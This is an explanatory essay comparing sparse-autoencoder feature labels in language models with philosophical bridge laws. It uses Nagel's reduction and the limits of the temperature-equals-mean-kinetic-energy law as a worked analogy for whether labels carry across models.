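# Do interpretability features match human concepts across models? A test by the standards of bridge laws

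## What a bridge law is and what a feature in a neural network is

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of which quantities inside a neural network respond to which inputs, and how those responses combine into an output. Researchers spend much of their time attaching labels, which are short descriptions in ordinary language, to the quantities they find. For example, a researcher who notices that one number inside a language model rises whenever the text mentions a colour might label it "colour words".

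A label of this kind connects the vocabulary of numbers, weights and directions inside a network to the vocabulary people use to talk about colours, courts and cats. Philosophers of science call a statement that connects two vocabularies in this way a bridge law. It links a term of one theory to a term of another, so that one can derive the first theory's laws from the second. The standard example is that temperature is mean molecular kinetic energy. Philosophers have argued for more than sixty years about what a bridge law asserts, what evidence it needs and which cases it covers. The same questions arise for labels, though interpretability researchers seldom phrase them this way.

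### Nagel's account of reduction

The current debate goes back to Ernest Nagel's *The Structure of Science* (1961). For Nagel, reducing a theory means explaining it by deducing its laws from another theory. Reducing Galileo's laws of falling bodies to Newton's mechanics raised no logical puzzle, because both used the same concepts. The laws of heat were harder to reduce to mechanics because they involve temperature, a concept that does not appear in the basic laws of mechanics.

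Nagel works through one small piece of that reduction, the Boyle-Charles law for ideal gases:

pV = kT

Here p is the pressure of the gas, V its volume, T its absolute temperature, and k a constant for a given mass of gas. Now picture the gas as a great many tiny, perfectly elastic balls that obey Newton's laws and exert forces only when they hit one another or the walls. Nobody can track each ball, so the derivation needs a statistical assumption: roughly, that a molecule is as likely to be in one small region of the container, with one small range of velocities, as in any other. Pressure is the average momentum that the molecules transfer to the walls. From these premises it follows that

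pV = 2E/3

where E is the mean kinetic energy of the molecules (strictly, that mean multiplied by the number of molecules). The left sides of the two equations agree. The right sides do not, and no algebra will turn E into T. Nagel closes the gap with an extra postulate, 2E/3 = kT, and the gas law follows at once.

The example illustrates two conditions for reduction. The first, connectability, requires assumptions that link each term peculiar to the reduced theory to terms of the reducing theory. The second, derivability, requires that the laws of the reduced theory follow logically from the reducing theory together with such assumptions. The links are needed because, apart from some exceptions that Nagel shows to be harmless, a term cannot appear in the conclusion of a valid deduction if it appears in none of the premises.

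Nagel considers three kinds of statement the postulate could be: an account of what a word means, a convention that scientists stipulate to connect a theoretical term with experiment, or a factual claim that evidence could refute. He rules out the first for temperature, because people who say that the milk is at 10 degrees are not talking about molecules, and most of them know nothing of the molecules in milk. He does not choose once and for all between convention and fact, because the answer depends on how the theory is set up. If temperature is the only link between kinetic energy and experiment, no experiment can test the postulate, and it works as a definition. But the kinetic theory also connects the energy of the molecules with viscosity and the flow of heat. If a physicist calculates the energy from measurements of those, the postulate is a hypothesis that can be tested by checking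 whether the energy is proportional to temperature.

When a bridge law is read as a factual claim, Nagel requires that one could in principle get independent evidence for each side of the link. He did not consider feature labels, but applying his requirement to them implies that a label is a factual hypothesis only if someone can tell whether the concept is present without consulting the network. If a researcher defines "legal citation" as whatever makes a certain internal number go up, no evidence could count against the label, so no one could learn anything about legal citations from it.

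Nagel considers the same move in physics. An objector proposes that scientists now use "temperature" to mean molecular energy, so no postulate is needed. Nagel replies that they may do so, but the sentence they then derive looks like the gas law and means something else. Anderson explains in *The Reduction of Theories*, a set of teaching slides on Nagel's chapter, that one still has to show that the old and new senses of the word cover the same cases.

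The two formal conditions are also rather easy to meet, since anyone can choose premises from which a desired conclusion follows. Nagel therefore asks that the premises have independent support. He remarks that physicists would have thought little of the kinetic theory if it had yielded only the Boyle-Charles law. The postulate about temperature would then have been ad hoc. It gained support because the theory connected many laws that had seemed unrelated and led to new ones. A label that someone wrote to fit twenty passages and then checked against the same twenty is still ad hoc.

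The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Reduction* lists criticisms of Nagel's account. According to one that bears directly on neural networks, the account covers only whole theories, while sciences such as biology and neuroscience often have no full-fledged theory. Interpretability has even less to work with, since there is no theory of legal citation with laws to derive. *Who's Afraid of Nagelian Reduction?* (Dizadji-Bahmani, Frigg and Hartmann, 2010) defends the account in general, arguing that its alleged difficulties either disappear on inspection or turn into substantive philosophical questions that do not undermine it. The outcome of this dispute matters little for labels. One can keep Nagel's demands that the link be explicit, that each side have its own evidence, and that something follow from the link, even where the "laws" are modest regularities about how a model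 treats certain text.

### Correlation, law and identity

"Temperature is mean kinetic energy" can express a stronger or weaker claim, and so can a feature's label. The weakest claim is that the two are correlated, meaning they tend to go together in the cases examined so far. This allows for exceptions and implies nothing about unexamined cases.

A two-way law is stronger. *Marrying the merits of Nagelian reduction and functional reduction* gives the textbook form:

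∀x (Fx ⇔ Px)

Under a bridge law, any x has the property F if and only if it has the property P, where F belongs to the theory being reduced and P to the reducing theory. This two-way link lets us replace F with P wherever F occurs in a law. Nagel points out in a footnote that some links run only from P to F. These don't allow the substitution, so the deduction will generally fail.

Identity is stronger still. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart, in *Sensations and Brain Processes* (1959), would not say that sensations are merely correlated with brain processes, because a correlation requires two things. "You cannot correlate something with itself," he wrote. Detectives correlate footprints with burglars, but not Bill Sikes the burglar with Bill Sikes. An identity involves one thing with two descriptions, so there is nothing left to explain about why the two go together.

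Philosophers disagree about how strong a bridge law must be. Robert Causey holds that bridge laws must be synthetic identities, meaning identities that no analysis of meanings could establish. McCauley, in *Hypothetical Identities and Ontological Economizing*, traces this demand to Causey's explanatory and ontological requirements for reduction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes weaker views, on which the two properties need only occur together, perhaps as a matter of natural law.

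Correlations, two-way laws and identities differ in what would refute them. A correlation can hold despite a few exceptions, but one clear counterexample refutes a two-way law, provided it comes from the law's domain, the set of systems for which its defenders assert it. The same counterexample refutes an identity, but an identity can also be false when the two-way law is true. Even if every animal with a heart also has kidneys, and vice versa, having a heart is not the same thing as having kidneys, since a surgeon could remove one and leave the other.

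### From neurons to sparse autoencoders

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. As a token passes through the layers of the network, each unit, or neuron, takes a numerical value called its activation. The activations at one place in the network form a list h of d numbers, where d is often several thousand. We can also think of this list as a point in a space of d dimensions.

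*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes how a neuron that stood only for the concept "blue" would behave. It would activate strongly at the word "blue" and stay near zero elsewhere, and changing its activation by hand would shift the output towards or away from blue things. Early investigators did find neurons that tracked quotation marks or brackets, but many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond strongly to several concepts with no connection that a person can see. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) notes that neuroscientists have found the same thing in brains. If a neuron fires on court cases and also on knitting patterns, its firing does not imply that a court case is present, so the neuron and the concept lack the double arrow that a bridge law requires.

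The leading explanation is the superposition hypothesis, according to which a network represents many more concepts than it has dimensions. A space has only as many mutually perpendicular directions as it has dimensions, but if small overlaps are allowed, a space with thousands of dimensions can hold vastly more. Each concept gets its own direction, and the interference between directions stays manageable as long as only a few concepts are present at once. Any single neuron then contributes to many directions, which is why it seems to respond to a mix of unrelated concepts.

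Superposition is still a hypothesis about large language models. Barez and colleagues stress that polysemantic neurons do not establish it. One study they cite found that neurons can become polysemantic even when there are enough neurons to represent each feature separately, and the methods designed to undo superposition can produce interpretable results even when there is no superposition.

The best known of those methods is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a small second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. Its first half, the encoder, turns the list h into a longer list z:

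z = σ(Wh + b)

Its second half, the decoder, uses z to rebuild the original:

ĥ = Dz

Training sets the matrices W and D and the offsets b. In the plain version, σ replaces negative numbers with zero. z usually has several times as many entries as h (four to eight times is standard for the middle layers of a model), but nearly all of z's entries are zero on any one token. Each column of D is a direction in the space of activations, so the SAE rewrites h as a sum of a few directions from a large set. A feature is one entry of z, together with its direction and its activation. The features an SAE has learned make up its dictionary.

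Training adjusts the SAE to make the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible on average over a large body of text:

‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared distance between the original activations and the copy. The second is the sum of the sizes of the entries of z, multiplied by a number λ that the experimenter picks. A higher λ gives fewer active features and a less accurate copy. The second term uses a sum of sizes instead of a count of active features because a count stays flat under small changes, so it has no slope that training can use. Training could still lower the loss without switching off any features, by making every entry of z smaller and every column of D longer to compensate. Designers prevent this by fixing the length of each column at one.

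No term in this loss refers to human concepts. Training favours accurate copies made from few parts, and only observation can show whether those parts correspond to anything people have a word for. Encouragingly, many features respond to a much narrower range of text than neurons do, and intervening on some of them changes a model's behaviour in the expected way. But networks do not always solve problems as people do. Sharkey and colleagues mention image models that recognise elephants more by the texture of their hide than by their shape, and a small network, similar in style to a language model, that learned to add numbers on a clock face using Fourier transforms, a method its investigators understood only afterwards.

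Newer SAE designs change what counts as an active feature, which affects any law stated about that feature. In a JumpReLU SAE, each feature has its own learned threshold, and values below it are set to zero. A Top-k SAE keeps only the k largest entries of z, with k commonly between 32 and 150, and sets the rest to zero. A feature in a Top-k SAE can therefore have a fairly large value on a legal citation and still be set to zero because k other features had larger values at the same token.

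The word "feature" is also ambiguous. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that researchers sometimes use it for a component inside the model and sometimes for what the component represents, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. Philosophers call the component the vehicle and what it represents the content. When "feature" can mean either, "the citation feature responds to citations" sounds true by definition, even though it is a claim that needs evidence. It is safer to use "feature" only for the entry in the dictionary and "concept" for the content.

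Williams and colleagues also question whether a network has one true set of features. Changing an SAE's settings can produce more or fewer features, finer or coarser, and experimenters have no principled way to choose among the results. One dictionary might have a single feature for legal citations, while a larger one has separate features for cases and statutes. They think this need not be a defect, since different divisions can serve different purposes. But it means a bridge law about a feature is always about a feature of a particular dictionary.

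### How a feature gets its label

Training produces tens of thousands of features or more, each identified only by an index number. To label a feature, researchers run a large body of text through the model, record the feature's activation at every token, and collect the passages where it was highest. Then a person, or more often another language model, reads those passages and writes down what they have in common. If the top passages for a feature contain strings like "410 U.S. 113" and "347 U.S. 483", the likely label is "legal citation".

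Sharkey and colleagues treat such a description as a hypothesis that must be validated separately. The usual automatic check is a prediction test. A language model receives the label and some further passages, without the feature's activations, and guesses where the feature is active. In one version, it guesses how strongly the feature activates at each token, and the score is the correlation between the guesses and the real values. In another, it sorts passages by whether they activate the feature, and the score is the share it gets right.

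Nagel's footnote helps show a bias in this procedure. The labeller sees passages on which the feature was strongly active. If all of them contain legal citations, that is evidence for a one-way link from strong activation to the presence of a citation. The labeller has not seen the citations on which the feature was inactive, or the many passages on which it was weakly active. A prediction test can correct for this only if it includes such cases. Otherwise, a label can score well even if the feature misses most citations. Even a perfect score would show only that the label and activation go together on the tested text.

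### A label written as a bridge law

Take an invented case. The home model, the one in which researchers found and labelled the feature, has lists of 4,096 activations at some middle layer. An SAE with eight times as many entries has a dictionary of 32,768 features, and the 4,217th has received the label "legal citation". In conversation people will say that feature 4,217 is the concept of legal citation. Written as a two-way law, this becomes:

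For every token t in the domain: feature 4,217 is active at t ⇔ t is part of a legal citation.

Writing the claim this way shows which details conversation leaves out. "Active" needs a threshold. "Part of a legal citation" needs a criterion that can be applied without looking at the feature, such as a law librarian's judgement. The domain needs to specify the model, the layer, the dictionary and the range of text, including whether that range covers Roman law or citations in Japanese. Using "is" instead of the double arrow makes the stronger claim that the feature is the model's concept of legal citation, not merely that it reliably accompanies that concept.

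Nagel's second condition requires that regularities stated in human vocabulary follow from the bridge law and facts about the network's weights and activations. Suppose researchers establish from those facts alone that whenever feature 4,217 is active, the model assigns a higher probability to a page number or a year as the next token. Together with the bridge law, this implies that the model assigns a higher probability to page numbers and years inside legal citations. Anyone can check this small regularity by giving the model some citations. If the check fails, either the finding about the network or the bridge law is wrong.

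All of this concerns one model. The claim about all models has a different logical shape:

For every model M in some class, the dictionary of M has a feature j such that, for every token t in the domain, j is active at t ⇔ t is part of a legal citation.

The general claim cannot include the number 4,217, which marks a position in one dictionary. Entry 4,217 of another SAE might respond to knitting patterns. Support for the general claim has to come from other models, because running another million passages through the home model gives no direct evidence about any other. Similarly, repeated measurements on one flask of gas would not show how far the identity of temperature with kinetic energy extends. The general claim might also fail because each model handles citations competently by different internal means, which philosophers call multiple realization.

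Interpretability researchers draw a related distinction between weak and strong universality. According to Barez and colleagues, weak universality is the idea that separately trained models converge on similar algorithms, possibly with different internal representations, while strong universality is the idea that the representations themselves converge. They find less support for strong universality, but people who copy a label from one model to another rely on it, usually without noticing.

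Copying labels is tempting because they take work to produce and some are freely available. Researchers have published ready-made SAEs for several models, including Gemma Scope for Google's Gemma 2 and Llama Scope for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, and the website Neuronpedia gives access to them. Imagine a law firm that uses feature 4,217 to find passages in which a model is producing citations, so that a clerk can check whether the cases exist. The firm then moves to a newer model, the target model, finds the feature that looks most similar, and gives it the old label. All the tests supporting that label were done in the home model, so in the target model it is an untested hypothesis. A mistake would be hard to spot, because the new feature will be active on some passages and the software will still display "legal citation" each time.

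## Where temperature equals mean kinetic energy and where it does not

Like the law firm's label, the textbook bridge law linking temperature with mean kinetic energy was first supported in one kind of system. Physicists have since largely worked out how far it extends. It holds for many systems besides the gas it came from, but it fails badly for some ordinary ones, including a glass of water and a copper wire.

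### Deriving the law for a gas

Take a box of length L and volume V that holds N molecules, each of mass m, so thinly spread that the forces between them hardly matter. A molecule travelling along the box at speed vₓ hits the end wall and bounces back, which changes its momentum by 2mvₓ. It returns to that wall after a time 2L/vₓ. Dividing the change by the time gives the average force the molecule exerts, mvₓ²/L, and dividing by the area of the wall gives its share of the pressure, mvₓ²/V. For all N molecules together:

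pV = N × (mean of mvₓ²)

Molecules in a gas at rest move equally in all three directions, so the mean of vₓ² is one third of the mean of v². A molecule's kinetic energy is ½mv². Writing ē for its mean value, we get

pV = (2/3)Nē

This is the mechanical equation in Nagel's example, with the number of molecules written out. The gas law for dilute gases, written the same way, is

pV = NkT

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. (Nagel's k was this constant multiplied by the number of molecules.) Nagel's postulate equates the two right sides, which gives

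ē = (3/2)kT

At 300 K, the temperature of a warm room, ē is 6.2 × 10⁻²¹ joules, or 0.039 electronvolts (eV). ē is the same for every dilute gas at this temperature. Helium atoms typically move at about 1,370 metres per second and xenon atoms at about 240, but a xenon atom is 33 times as heavy, so their mean kinetic energies are equal. ē includes only the energy of a molecule's movement as a whole, and not, for example, the energy of an oxygen molecule's rotation.

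Kinetic energy was not obviously the right quantity beforehand, and lecture slides from NYU list some earlier proposals. Rumford, in 1804, took temperature to be the frequency at which molecules vibrate about fixed positions. John Herapath made it proportional to their speed in 1820, and John Waterston to mv² in 1843. In the derivation, pressure is proportional to the square of the speed, so if Herapath were right, the pressure in a sealed box would grow as the square of the temperature. It actually grows in proportion to absolute temperature, which fits Waterston's proposal.

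### Particles that exert forces on one another

The link between temperature and mean kinetic energy holds even when molecules crowd together, provided the particles obey classical mechanics. The gas law does fail under crowding, and because the derivation ignored forces between molecules, many people wrongly conclude that the link also holds only for ideal gases.

The proof comes from classical statistical mechanics, which assigns a probability to every possible combination of positions and velocities. For a body at temperature T, that probability is proportional to e^(−H/kT), where H is the total energy. H is a sum of two parts, one depending only on velocities and the other, U, only on positions:

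H = (sum of ½mv² over all particles) + U

The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, so the probability splits into a factor for velocities and a factor for positions. The forces, however complicated, affect only U, which appears only in the factor for positions. Each component of a particle's velocity therefore follows a bell curve proportional to e^(−mvₓ²/2kT), which has variance kT/m. The mean of ½mvₓ² is then ½kT, and adding the three directions gives a mean kinetic energy of (3/2)kT. The law holds as exactly for a classical liquid or crystal as for a thin gas.

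This argument appears in *What is temperature?* (2026), a blog post by a physicist who used to teach thermodynamics. The post nonetheless opens with "Temperature is NOT the average kinetic energy", because the proof depends on classical mechanics, which most solids at room temperature do not fully obey.

### Vibrating atoms, water and copper

An atom in a solid vibrates about its place like a weight on a spring. Quantum mechanics allows such an oscillator only certain energies, separated by equal steps, and does not let it come to rest even at absolute zero. Dividing the size of one step by k gives a characteristic temperature, θ, which is higher for stiffer springs and lighter atoms. For vibration along a single line, the mean kinetic energy is

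ē = (kθ/4) coth(θ/2T)

where coth x stands for (eˣ + e⁻ˣ)/(eˣ − e⁻ˣ). The classical value for one line is ½kT.

Consider two oscillators at 300 K. If θ is 200 K, coth(1/3) is 3.11 and ē is about 155.5k (k times 155.5 kelvins). If θ is 2,000 K, coth(3.33) is 1.0025 and ē is about 501k. The classical value is 150k for both, so the first oscillator's ē is about 4% above it and the second's is more than three times as high, although a thermometer would give the same reading for both.

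The stiff oscillator keeps nearly all of this energy when it cools, and at 100 K it still has 500k. If it then touches the other oscillator, still at 300 K, heat flows into the stiff one even though it already has over three times as much kinetic energy. Judging temperature by kinetic energy would therefore give the wrong direction for the heat flow.

The formula also shows when the classical law becomes accurate. Well above θ, the relative error is roughly θ²/12T², which drops below 1% once T exceeds about 2.9θ, or about 5,800 K for the stiff oscillator. Whole crystals have a similar characteristic value, the Debye temperature, which *What is temperature?* puts between 200 and 1,000 K for most solids. In the standard Debye model, the mean kinetic energy at 300 K is about 2% above the classical value if the Debye temperature is 200 K, and about 50% above if it is 1,000 K.

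Romanelli, Ceriotti and colleagues (2013), in *Direct Measurement of Competing Quantum Effects on the Kinetic Energy*, measured the discrepancy by firing neutrons at heavy water, in which deuterium replaces ordinary hydrogen. A fast enough neutron strikes a single nucleus, and the pattern of scattering shows how the nuclei were moving. In the liquid at 300 K, deuterium nuclei had a mean kinetic energy of 111.3 millielectronvolts (meV) and oxygen nuclei 61.6 meV, each with an uncertainty of about 3 meV. The classical law gives 38.8 meV for both. Temperatures calculated from the measured energies with ē = (3/2)kT would be 861 K for the deuterium and 477 K for the oxygen, even though both are in the same liquid.

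How well the law holds for water also depends on which particles one tests. It is badly wrong for the nuclei but nearly right for whole molecules. Romanelli and colleagues calculated a mean kinetic energy of 42.1 meV for whole heavy-water molecules, within 9% of the classical figure.

Ramírez and Herrero (2011), in *Kinetic energy of protons in ice Ih and water*, simulated ordinary water. At 270 K the mean kinetic energy was 14.28 kilojoules per mole for the hydrogen nuclei and 5.04 for the oxygen nuclei, while the classical value for both is 3.37. In ice at the same temperature the values were slightly higher, at 14.42 and 5.09. The difference between ice and water is the least certain of these results, because some neutron experiments had suggested the opposite. *The Anisotropy of the Proton Momentum Distribution in Water* (2018) also reports that experiments on room-temperature water consistently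 give kinetic energies about 7% below the models. This discrepancy is small, given that the simulated hydrogen value is more than four times the classical one.

The conduction electrons in copper are much further from the law. Copper has about one for each atom, or 8.5 × 10²⁸ per cubic metre. No two electrons can occupy the same quantum state, so they fill the available states from the lowest energy upwards. The top of the filled range, the Fermi energy, depends on how tightly the electrons are packed:

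E_F = (ħ²/2m)(3π²n)^(2/3)

Here ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π, m is the mass of an electron and n is the number of electrons per unit volume. For copper the formula gives about 7.0 eV. The mean kinetic energy over all the filled states is three fifths of that, or 4.2 eV, while the classical law gives 0.039 eV at 300 K. Heating the copper from 300 K to 600 K raises the electrons' mean kinetic energy by less than 0.02%, whereas under the classical law it would double.

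A physicist could have predicted this failure by comparing two lengths, without measuring any energies. Quantum mechanics assigns every particle a wavelength, which is shorter for heavier particles and at higher temperatures. A gas behaves classically when the typical wavelength is much shorter than the distance between neighbouring particles. Nitrogen molecules in a room meet this condition, with a wavelength of about 0.02 nanometres and a distance of about 3.4 nanometres. Electrons in copper do not, because their wavelength is 4.3 nanometres and the distance between them is 0.23 nanometres.

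### Fast particles, radiation and spins

A gas can also leave the law's domain by moving too fast. The expression ½mv² is accurate only for particles much slower than light. Close to the speed of light, c, a particle's energy is nearly qc, where q is its momentum. The argument about the box still works if it is put more generally:

pV = (N/3) × (mean of momentum × speed)

For slow particles, momentum times speed is mv², which is twice the kinetic energy. For particles near the speed of light, it is qc, which is approximately the kinetic energy. The mechanical half of the derivation therefore becomes pV = (1/3)Nē. The gas law has not changed, so ē is now 3kT. Electrons approach this value at temperatures well above six billion kelvins. Atomic nuclei mixed in with them at the same temperature would still be slow and would average (3/2)kT, about half the mean kinetic energy of the electrons.

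This result concerns a gas that is at rest as a whole. Relativity also makes it harder to say what temperature is. *T Falls Apart* (Chua 2023) examines four ways of establishing temperature: the Carnot process (an idealised heat engine), the thermometer, kinetic theory and black-body radiation. These agree in classical physics, but Chua argues that they no longer agree when extended to special relativity.

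Radiation has a temperature but no molecules. If someone pumps all the air out of a hot oven, the walls still fill the space with radiation, and a thermometer inside still gives a reading. Treating photons, the particles of light, as molecules preserves only part of the law. Their mean energy is about 2.70kT, so it is proportional to temperature, but their number also changes because the walls constantly emit and absorb them. Doubling the temperature doubles the mean energy per photon and multiplies the number of photons by eight, so the total energy goes up sixteenfold.

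In some systems the relevant energy has nothing to do with motion. The University of Cambridge's *The Fundamentals of Statistical Mechanics*, a set of lecture notes, describes N particles fixed in position, each of which is either "spin down", with energy 0, or "spin up", with energy ε. When their total energy is E, their temperature satisfies

1/T = (k/ε) ln(Nε/E − 1)

With a tenth of the spins up, T is 0.46ε/k. With half of them up, 1/T is zero and the temperature is infinite. With nine tenths up, the logarithm is negative and T is −0.46ε/k. No kinetic energy could correspond to a negative temperature, because kinetic energy is never below zero. Experimenters can briefly produce such states by flipping all the spins in a sample at once. Although its temperature is negative, the sample is very hot and gives up energy to any body at a positive temperature. Notes from National Tsing Hua University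 tell students who meet spin systems to abandon the intuition that temperature is proportional to the average energy of each constituent.

### What all these systems have in common

Gases, light and spins can all have temperatures because temperature is defined by how heat flows between bodies in thermal contact. Two bodies are in thermal equilibrium if heat can pass between them but no net heat does. According to the zeroth law of thermodynamics, if bodies A and B are each in thermal equilibrium with a third body C, they are also in equilibrium with each other. This is why thermometers work. If C is a thermometer and gives the same reading on A as on B, no net heat will flow when A touches B. We can therefore sort bodies into groups whose members exchange no net heat, and assign each group a number as its temperature, without knowing what the bodies are made of.

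The zeroth law leaves open which numbers to use. Statistical mechanics settles that by counting. Let Ω be the number of microscopic states available to a body with energy E. Its entropy is S = k ln Ω, and its temperature is defined by

1/T = dS/dE

with the volume held constant. So 1/T is the entropy a body gains for each extra unit of energy.

This definition matches the ordinary experience that heat flows from warmer bodies to cooler ones. When one joule of heat passes from a large body at 300 K to a large body at 200 K, the warmer body loses 1/300 of a joule per kelvin of entropy and the cooler one gains 1/200, so the total rises by 1/600. Because k is so small, this increase multiplies the number of available states by about e^(10²⁰). The two bodies are overwhelmingly likely to end up among the new states, so nobody will ever see the joule go back by itself. Heat stops flowing when a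 transfer in either direction would no longer raise the total entropy, which happens when the temperatures are equal.

The kinetic law follows from this definition when its conditions hold. Take N slow, classical particles that exert no forces on one another. If their total energy is E, the squares of their 3N velocity components must add up to 2E/m. The allowed combinations form the surface of a sphere in 3N dimensions, with a radius proportional to √E. Since N is enormous, the number of states grows essentially as the radius to the power 3N, or as E^(3N/2). Taking the logarithm gives

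S = (3N/2)k ln E + a constant

so dS/dE is 3Nk/2E. Setting this equal to 1/T gives E/N = (3/2)kT.

The same method gives the other results. For particles moving near the speed of light, energy is proportional to momentum rather than to its square. The number of states then grows as E^(3N), twice the earlier power, so the mean energy is 3kT instead of (3/2)kT. For the spins, Ω is the number of ways to choose which of the N spins are up, and differentiating its logarithm gives the formula that allowed negative temperatures. In copper, the states slightly above most electrons in energy are already filled, so only electrons near the top of the filled range can absorb heat.

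Since 2019 the International System of Units has set the size of the kelvin by fixing Boltzmann's constant at exactly 1.380649 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. This did not define temperature as kinetic energy, as some people believe it did, and the kinetic law still does not hold for the electrons in copper.

### Objections to the identity even for gases

Some philosophers think the identity is mistaken even for the gas that Nagel used as an example. Needham (2010), in *Nagel's analysis of reduction*, points out that a gas always has a mean kinetic energy but has a temperature only at equilibrium. If every molecule in a box has just been set moving at the same speed, the mean kinetic energy might be 6.2 × 10⁻²¹ joules, the value for a gas at 300 K, but the gas has no temperature until collisions have spread the speeds out.

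Needham argues that defining temperature as mean kinetic energy is circular if the definition is restricted to gases in equilibrium. In microscopic terms, equilibrium means that the energies follow the Boltzmann distribution, in which the number of particles with energy U is proportional to e^(−U/kT), and this expression already contains T. The usual derivation of the distribution has the same problem. It yields e^(βU), with β unknown, and physicists find that β is −1/kT only by borrowing 1/T = dS/dE from thermodynamics. Needham concludes that the molecular theory and thermodynamics complement each other, and that neither reduces to the other.

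Someone defending the identity could avoid the circular definition by requiring only that the energies follow e^(βU) for some negative number β, without saying how β relates to temperature. The mean kinetic energy is then −3/(2β), which does not contain T. But Needham's point about the derivation still stands, because connecting β with the reading on a thermometer still requires a bridge law between the two theories.

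Needham also lists things that have temperatures without sharing a molecular basis, including radiation, the nuclear spins in a lithium chloride crystal, and a body that is melting. The melting body is a poor example. Needham says its mean kinetic energy rises while its temperature does not, but on the classical account the heat goes into pulling the molecules apart and their mean kinetic energy stays the same.

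Kuipers (1982) raised an earlier objection in *The Reduction of Phenomenological to Kinetic Thermostatics*, accepting that ē = (3/2)kT is true of gases but denying that it is the basic identity. One reason is that the derivation works equally well in reverse. From pV = NkT and ē = (3/2)kT, we can deduce pV = (2/3)Nē, which would reduce the behaviour of molecules to the gas law. Kuipers thinks a reduction to smaller parts should run in only one direction. The other reason is that Kuipers, like Causey, requires the bridge laws in a reduction to be identities, which need no explanation. But ē = (3/2)kT does seem to need one, because the scale on which we measure T exists only because of certain facts about gases, chiefly that they all behave alike when they are thin enough.

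Kuipers therefore starts from a different identity, one that does not mention a temperature scale: for two gases, being in thermal equilibrium is the same thing as having equal mean kinetic energy. Kuipers also identifies measured pressure with the impact of molecules, and assumes that at least one gas obeys pV = (2/3)Nē when dilute. The two identities, this assumption and the facts that make a temperature scale possible together imply ē = (3/2)kT. The backwards derivation no longer works, because the gas laws and the two identities alone do not imply that any gas obeys the molecular equation.

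The entropy definition provides a further explanation of the equilibrium identity, although Kuipers writes that asking for one "seems absurd". Bodies in equilibrium have equal dS/dE, and for slow, free, classical particles dS/dE depends only on the mean kinetic energy. Kuipers's identity fails where those conditions fail. The deuterium and oxygen nuclei in heavy water are in equilibrium but have very unequal mean kinetic energies. Kuipers made the claim only for gases, so heavy water does not refute it. But the very hot mixture of electrons and nuclei is a gas, so even for gases the claim must be restricted to slow particles.

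### Why the failures have no percentage

Any percentage for how often the law fails would depend almost entirely on which set of cases we chose to count. In a copper wire at 300 K, the law is accurate to within about 7% for the atoms but wrong by a factor of more than a hundred for the conduction electrons. There is one conduction electron per atom, so the law holds for half of these particles. Measured by mass, it holds for more than 99.999% of the wire. If we count particles across the whole universe, the law almost never holds, because photons outnumber atoms by more than a billion to one. All of these figures are correct, but none would help anyone predict what happens in liquid helium.

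The law holds for bodies in equilibrium whose particles are slow and behave classically, whatever forces act between them. A physicist can check these conditions before measuring any kinetic energy and, if one fails, can often calculate what replaces (3/2)kT. The boundary is not always sharp. For a vibrating atom, the law's error shrinks gradually as the temperature rises, so the temperature above which the law applies depends on how much error one will accept.

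A success rate for a copied label has the same weakness as a percentage for the wire. If "legal citation" passes its tests in eight of ten target models, that rate depends partly on which models researchers chose, and including close relatives of the home model could inflate it. To make a claim by kind, researchers would instead have to name a property of models, perhaps training data or size, that determines whether the label holds. Physicists could find the relevant properties because they had a definition of temperature that did not mention molecules, and a theory that let them calculate dS/dE for each new system. Interpretability researchers can often recognise a legal citation without looking inside a model, but they have no comparable theory for calculating which models will have a single feature for it.

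## Stating the claim so that it can fail, and choosing the tests

Without a theory that predicts which models share a feature, researchers have to find out by testing, and a test needs a claim that some result would contradict. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, make falsifiability part of their definition of mechanistic interpretability, but *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes the field as still largely qualitative and dependent on human judgement. A label alone is too vague to falsify. If feature 4,217 is labelled "legal citation" but is inactive on a citation in a footnote, a defender of the label can reply that footnotes never counted, or, if it is active on a chess score, that the activation is too weak to matter.

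### Filling in the claim

Researchers can close off these replies by settling the details in writing before they collect any test passages. For the invented citation feature, the result might be:

In version 1 of the home model, feature 4,217 of dictionary A, measured at the output of layer 16, has an activation above 2 at a token if and only if a law librarian who cannot see the activations marks that token as part of a citation of a published court decision or statute. The claim covers English text from court filings, newspapers and web pages. It fails if precision or recall is below 90%.

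Precision is the share of the feature's firings that are cases of the concept, and recall is the share of the concept's cases on which the feature fires. The claim has to allow for some error, because otherwise a single mistake by the librarian would refute it.

The librarian also needs a written definition of a citation, because no measurement of the network can settle whether "Id. at 12", lawyers' shorthand for the source just cited, counts as one. *The Architecture of Inter-Level Representation* (Sticker, 2026) argues that any link between a detailed description and a coarser one depends on first choosing what counts as the same thing at the coarser level, and that neither level's theory supplies that choice. Biologists, for instance, have not settled on one stable definition of a gene in seventy years of molecular biology.

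The test text has to distinguish the concept from similar concepts. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "equivalence class" for a set of hypotheses that the available evidence cannot tell apart. If sentiment and topic always change together in the data, for example, no analysis of those data can show which of them a feature tracks. Similarly, "legal citation" cannot be told apart from "abbreviation between two numbers" until the test text includes references to scientific journals, which often have that form too.

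Whether the claim must hold in one direction or both depends on its use. Needham points out that Nagel's scheme often requires only a one-way implication, although many critics assume an equivalence. For example, the prediction about page numbers inside citations requires only the implication from citation to activity. But people usually write labels from passages that support the reverse implication, from activity to citation.

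Joshi and colleagues also sort the verbs in claims by the evidence they require. Observation is enough for "is active on" or "predicts". "Influences" and "mediates" require an intervention, which means setting or removing an activation by hand to see what changes in the output. "Represents" and "encodes" suggest that the feature is how the model itself handles the concept, which ordinary interventions do not establish. Joshi and colleagues had a language model compare 186 claims from 50 papers with the methods behind them, and about half could be read as claiming more than the method supported. This estimate is rough, at 53.5% in the main analysis and 42% when the same language model repeated the task with a fixed prompt. It measures only wording, and Joshi and colleagues warn against citing it as a sign that the findings are wrong.

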